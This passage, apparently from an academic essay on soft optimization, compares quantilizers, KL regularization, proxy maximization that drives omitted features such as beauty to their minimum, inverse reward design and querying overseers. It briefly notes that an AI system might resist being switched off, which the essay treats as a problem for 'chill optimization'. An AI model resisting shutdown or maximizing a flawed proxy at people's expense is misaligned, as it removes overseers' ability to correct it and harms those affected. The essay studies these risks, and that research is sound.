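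Once the coin lands heads, however, the person is left with an ambiguous bet on green, which is what they wanted to avoid, so they may prefer to keep flipping. The quantilizer has the same problem. Its worst case is −5 if it draws D and 0.89 if it draws C. A new draw has a worst case of 1.30, so an agent that reapplied the maximin rule would always want to draw again.

In *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, Akita and Nakamura (2025) develop a theory in which the timing of randomization matters. They distinguish randomizing after the uncertainty resolves, which evens out the payoffs across states, from randomizing before it resolves, which leaves the agent with one ambiguous option or another. In their example, a coin decides whether someone unfamiliar with both Athens and Beijing bets on the temperature in one or the other, so the coin only adds a second thing to be unsure about. Gilboa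 and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion concerns the first kind of randomization, so it supports a random draw by the agent only if timing doesn't matter.

Defenders of soft optimization have three replies. First, designers can write a program that samples once and acts, which gives a machine the commitment that a person may lack. Second, if the agent makes thousands of similar decisions, its average result will be close to the guaranteed 1.30 or above it, so the hedge doesn't depend on anyone being satisfied with a single draw. Third, C and D tie under the least favourable prior, so the agent has no reason to disobey the draw, although it has no reason to obey it either. Only the first reply, commitment, helps with a single irreversible decision, and the designers have to judge the policy before the draw.

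Kuzmics and colleagues tested whether people endorse the hedge after thinking about it. Some participants could ask the experimenter to place their bet according to a coin flipped after the balls were drawn, while others could only imagine a coin. Some first watched two short videos, one explaining the hedge and the other explaining that the chance of winning is unknown once the coin has landed.

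| Share betting on white | Before videos | After both videos |
|---|---|---|
| Coin available | 37% | 23% |
| No coin available | 45% | 58% |

The researchers conclude that ambiguity aversion has broader appeal on reflection than expected utility. The evidence is suggestive at best, because each group had only 54 to 60 people and neither change was significant at the 5% level. Without a coin, the video explaining the hedge *lowered* the share to 27% when people saw it alone. The results fit the idea that people value a random hedge more when somebody else carries it out.

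### Plans that reverse

Ambiguity aversion can also make an agent abandon its plan as it learns. Suppose it has bet on "black or yellow" in Ellsberg's urn and will be told whether the ball is yellow before the bet becomes final. If the ball is yellow, "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" both win. If it isn't, the choice is between black and red. When the agent updates each prior separately, the chance of red is at least 1/3, while the chance of black could be zero. The agent therefore switches to "red or yellow", whose guaranteed chance of winning, as judged at the start, is 1/3 instead of 2/3. If it foresaw this switch, it would pay not to be told.

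One remedy is to make the agent keep to its original plan, which again requires commitment. Another is to enlarge the set of priors until the plan and the later choice agree, here by letting the chance of yellow and the chance of red among the non-yellow balls vary independently. The agent then prefers "red or yellow" from the start, but only because it now ignores the known fact that 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow.

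KL regularization avoids this problem because the KL divergence of a whole plan is the sum of the expected divergences at its steps. An agent that recalculates halfway with the same τ and π0 will therefore continue as planned. By contrast, an agent that quantilizes a whole plan with q = 0.1 and later quantilizes the remainder with the same q can raise its largest probability ratio from 10 to 100.

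### What happens to features the proxy omits

The second view, that designers should improve the agent's beliefs and then maximize, assumes they can improve those beliefs enough. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a case where the proxy still leaves out something that matters. The state of the world is a list of features, such as a video site's advertising revenue and its users' well-being. True value increases with every feature, but resources are limited, and each feature has a lowest possible level. The proxy increases with the features it includes and ignores the rest.

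They prove that if optimizing the proxy leads to a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum there. If one were not, the agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an included feature. The proxy would then rise, so the state could not have been final.

Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) illustrates this with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, where neither feature can be negative. True value is highest, at about 6.64, when both features are about 3.32. Suppose the agent starts at (3, 3) and uses up the spare resources before it sacrifices any beauty.

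| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| One unit of beauty lost | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| Two units lost | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Final state | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Giving up the first unit of beauty adds 0.42 units of happiness and giving up the last adds only 0.08, but the agent gives up both because its objective doesn't include beauty.

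The theorem alone doesn't imply that maximizing is harmful. From (2, 2), the agent also ends at 4.25, which is better than the 4 it started with. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which the loss becomes arbitrarily large, but it requires that some omitted feature can fall far enough, and Neth points out that it excludes any true value function with a lower limit. Neth offers two other conditions:

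- *Minimal Balance*: in every state with the highest possible true value, some omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best outcome.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then ends below the starting point.

Minimal Balance and Actual Balance both hold at (3, 3), but only Minimal Balance holds at (2, 2). Actual Balance seems reasonable for an agent with broad influence over a tolerable world. It is less plausible for an agent with a narrow task, which may be unable to affect most of the omitted features.

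A proxy can also fail without omitting anything. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider a finite set of states with values from 0 to 1 and prove that if people rate no state as perfect, an error about a single state is enough to allow a catastrophic proxy. In their railway example, the agent values three of four switch settings correctly but gives a value of 1 to the fourth, which causes a crash, so a maximizer chooses that setting.

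This shows that such a proxy exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason to limit optimization, for instance with quantilizers. But a quantilizer helps only if crashes are rare under π0. If all four settings are equally likely, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 causes a crash half the time.

### Usable and faithful utility functions

Neth concludes that decision theory faces a dilemma. A utility function broad enough to capture everything people value is too complicated to write down, but maximizing a narrower, usable one eventually does harm. Requiring an agent to satisfy the axioms of rational choice or the axioms for ambiguity doesn't help, because an agent with terrible goals can satisfy either set.

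Neth's most practical suggestion is "chill optimization". The agent optimizes the best available proxy until people see true value start to fall. They then stop it, look for a better proxy, and repeat. In the happiness example, stopping at the right moment gives a true value of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. People only need to know whether true value is rising or falling, whereas the angle-based stopping rule requires an estimate of how far the proxy and the true value differ.

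That can be difficult, as Neth acknowledges. Harm may appear late, and it may have causes unrelated to the agent. If the designers notice the decline only after two units of beauty are gone, true value has already fallen to 5.17. An AI system might also resist being switched off. And if a single step can do irreversible damage, stopping afterward is too late to prevent it.

### Learning more about the true value

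If designers can learn more about V, they may not need a soft rule. *Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the proxy as evidence about what its designers wanted in the situations they had in mind. The agent assumes that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in those situations, and uses Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards would explain the proxy.

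Suppose the designers wrote the four scores while thinking of tasks in which D was unavailable. Any score for D would have produced the same behaviour in those tasks, so its score of 5 is no evidence of its true value. The agent falls back on its prior for D, and chooses C if the prior mean is below 2. It needs a good model of how the designers wrote the proxy, but no penalty or base distribution. In the original experiments, the agent still relied partly on caution, because it planned for bad cases among the rewards it considered plausible.

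The agent could also ask an overseer before choosing. Suppose again that D is worth 5 with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise, while C is worth 2, so C is the better choice without more information. If the agent could learn D's value first, it would choose D 80% of the time and C otherwise, for an average of 0.8·5 + 0.2·2 = 4.4, which is 2.4 more than C alone. An overseer who gives the right answer 90% of the time would raise the average to 3.72, a gain of 1.72. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages only 1.80, so asking is better than either kind of caution unless the effort of asking outweighs the gain.

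For an expected utility maximizer, free information never has a negative expected value, because the agent can always ignore it. But the agent calculates that value from its own model of the overseer, which can be wrong. Suppose the overseer is right 90% of the time when D is good, but approves of D every time it is bad, because people miss the same flaws that the proxy misses. An agent that trusts the 90% figure expects 3.72 and gets −0.24, which is worse than if it hadn't asked.

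Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a designer who can replace the proxy at regular intervals. If the agent may waste resources, the maximin choice is to switch the agent off at once, since it could destroy an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy. If the agent never wastes resources, the designer can choose a proxy of the features that currently matter most per unit of resources, and improving that proxy raises true value, at least near the present state. If the agent also holds all features outside the proxy constant, and each proxy trades off the most and least important features, repeated updates lead to the best possible state. Neth objects that this method requires measuring how much each feature matters, and people use proxies because they can't measure that.

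### When softness is still needed

Learning removes the need for soft optimization when answers are easy to get, reliable, and available before the agent does anything irreversible. If D is one of a few known options and an expert can examine it, designers should have the expert examine it and let the agent act on the result.

Softness is still useful if people can't judge the actions a strong optimizer finds, or if their judgements share the proxy's errors. In the overseer example, more questions would only have made the agent more confident. The quantilizer does not depend on the overseer's answer, so with the same odds it would still have averaged 1.80. Demski's worry that an agent will eventually stop asking and maximize whatever mixture of hypotheses remains also applies here.

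The two approaches can also depend on each other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for an agent that doesn't waste resources holds only in a neighbourhood of the current state, so the agent must not change the world faster than people can revise the proxy. Limiting how far the agent moves between updates is a form of soft optimization.
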